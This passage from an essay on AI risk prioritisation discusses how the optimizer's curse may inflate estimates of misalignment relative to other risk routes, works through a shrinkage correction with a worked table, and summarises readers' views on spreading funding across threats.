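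Experts disagree enormously about AI risk as a whole. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* cites a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. But much of this disagreement is probably about whether AI will be that powerful or dangerous at all. Someone who is wrong about that will overestimate or underestimate every AI route together, which doesn't affect how the routes rank. titotal left such shared errors out of the simulation and expects that including them would weaken the curse.

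The choice between AI routes depends on their relative sizes. Estimates of these could still be substantially wrong, since the researchers surveyed in 2021 disagreed widely about relative sizes too. It is therefore quite plausible that a route's relative size is overestimated by a factor of two or three, enough to make an ordinary route look dominant.

Agreement between forecasters is only modest reassurance. titotal suggests that AI tops so many lists of threats because a close-knit community passed on an early overestimate. In 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, considered a war fought with nanotechnology the greatest threat, but he later decided it was AI. Jack_S replies that many people identified the danger from AI independently, often long before anyone ranked threats, and that recent evidence of AI capabilities has strengthened the case. That is a good reason to take AI seriously,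 but a weaker reason to trust any particular estimate of misalignment's share of the risk. Most published estimates come from people who have read one another's work, so they may contain the same mistakes.

If the curse has inflated estimates of AI risk as a whole, blocking a route is worth less, but this doesn't support the objection that blocking it changes nothing. If Christiano's 2023 figures were all 100 times too high, total risk would be 0.46%. Blocking takeover would then lower total risk by only about 0.2 percentage points, but that is almost exactly the full risk from takeover.

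### Shrinking the estimates

The usual correction is to move each estimate toward what one would have guessed before studying that option. titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, explains the version from Smith and Winkler's paper:

corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior guess

w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

If the errors are half as spread out as the true values, w is 0.8. If the two spreads are equal, w is 0.5.

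A reasonable prior guess for a route is the average of all the routes. In the example where misalignment is at 80% and everything else is at 10%, the average is 45%, and shrinking both estimates toward it gives these results:

| Weight on the estimates (w) | Misalignment | Everything else | Gain from blocking misalignment | Gain from blocking everything else | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
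| 1 | 80% | 10% | 72 points | 2 points | 36 |
| 0.8 | 73% | 17% | 61 points | 5 points | 13 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 27.5% | 45 points | 10 points | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 52% | 38% | 32 points | 18 points | 1.8 |

Misalignment stays ahead in every row because shrinking both estimates by the same proportion doesn't change their order. But its advantage falls quickly because the gains depend on odds. At a weight of 0.5, work on the other routes would match work on misalignment if it removed 4.4 times as large a fraction of its target, instead of 36 times.

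The correction matters even more if misalignment consists of four separate problems. At a weight of 0.5, solving one of them gains about 7.6 points, which is less than the 10 points from blocking everything else. (Everything else is presumably several problems too, so the fairest comparison is between single projects on each side.)

Shrinking the estimates toward a prior guess can reverse their order if one is less reliable than the other. Suppose misalignment is estimated at 40% and misuse at 30%, and the prior guess for both is 20%. If the evidence on misalignment deserves a weight of 0.2 and the evidence on misuse deserves 0.8, the corrected estimates are 24% for misalignment and 28% for misuse. The evidence on misuse might deserve more weight because developers can already test whether a model helps people make weapons, while the worst forms of misalignment may appear only in systems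 that nobody has built.

Nobody knows the right weights, though. titotal points out that people can observe only the estimates, not the true values or the errors, so a correction may introduce new mistakes. The prior guess also depends on how the routes are divided. Splitting misuse into three smaller routes lowers the average, and so lowers the corrected figure for misalignment, even though nothing about misalignment has changed.

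Readers of the simulation also disagreed about whether the curse is a reason to spread money across threats. One thought it trivially was, because the apparent top threat is probably not the real one. Another, simon, replied that if all the estimates are equally unreliable, the threat that looks largest is still the best single bet. MaxReith added that diminishing returns would still favor spreading the money. Jack_S supported working on an uncertain route for a different reason, that good research there could show many other people whether the route deserves their effort.
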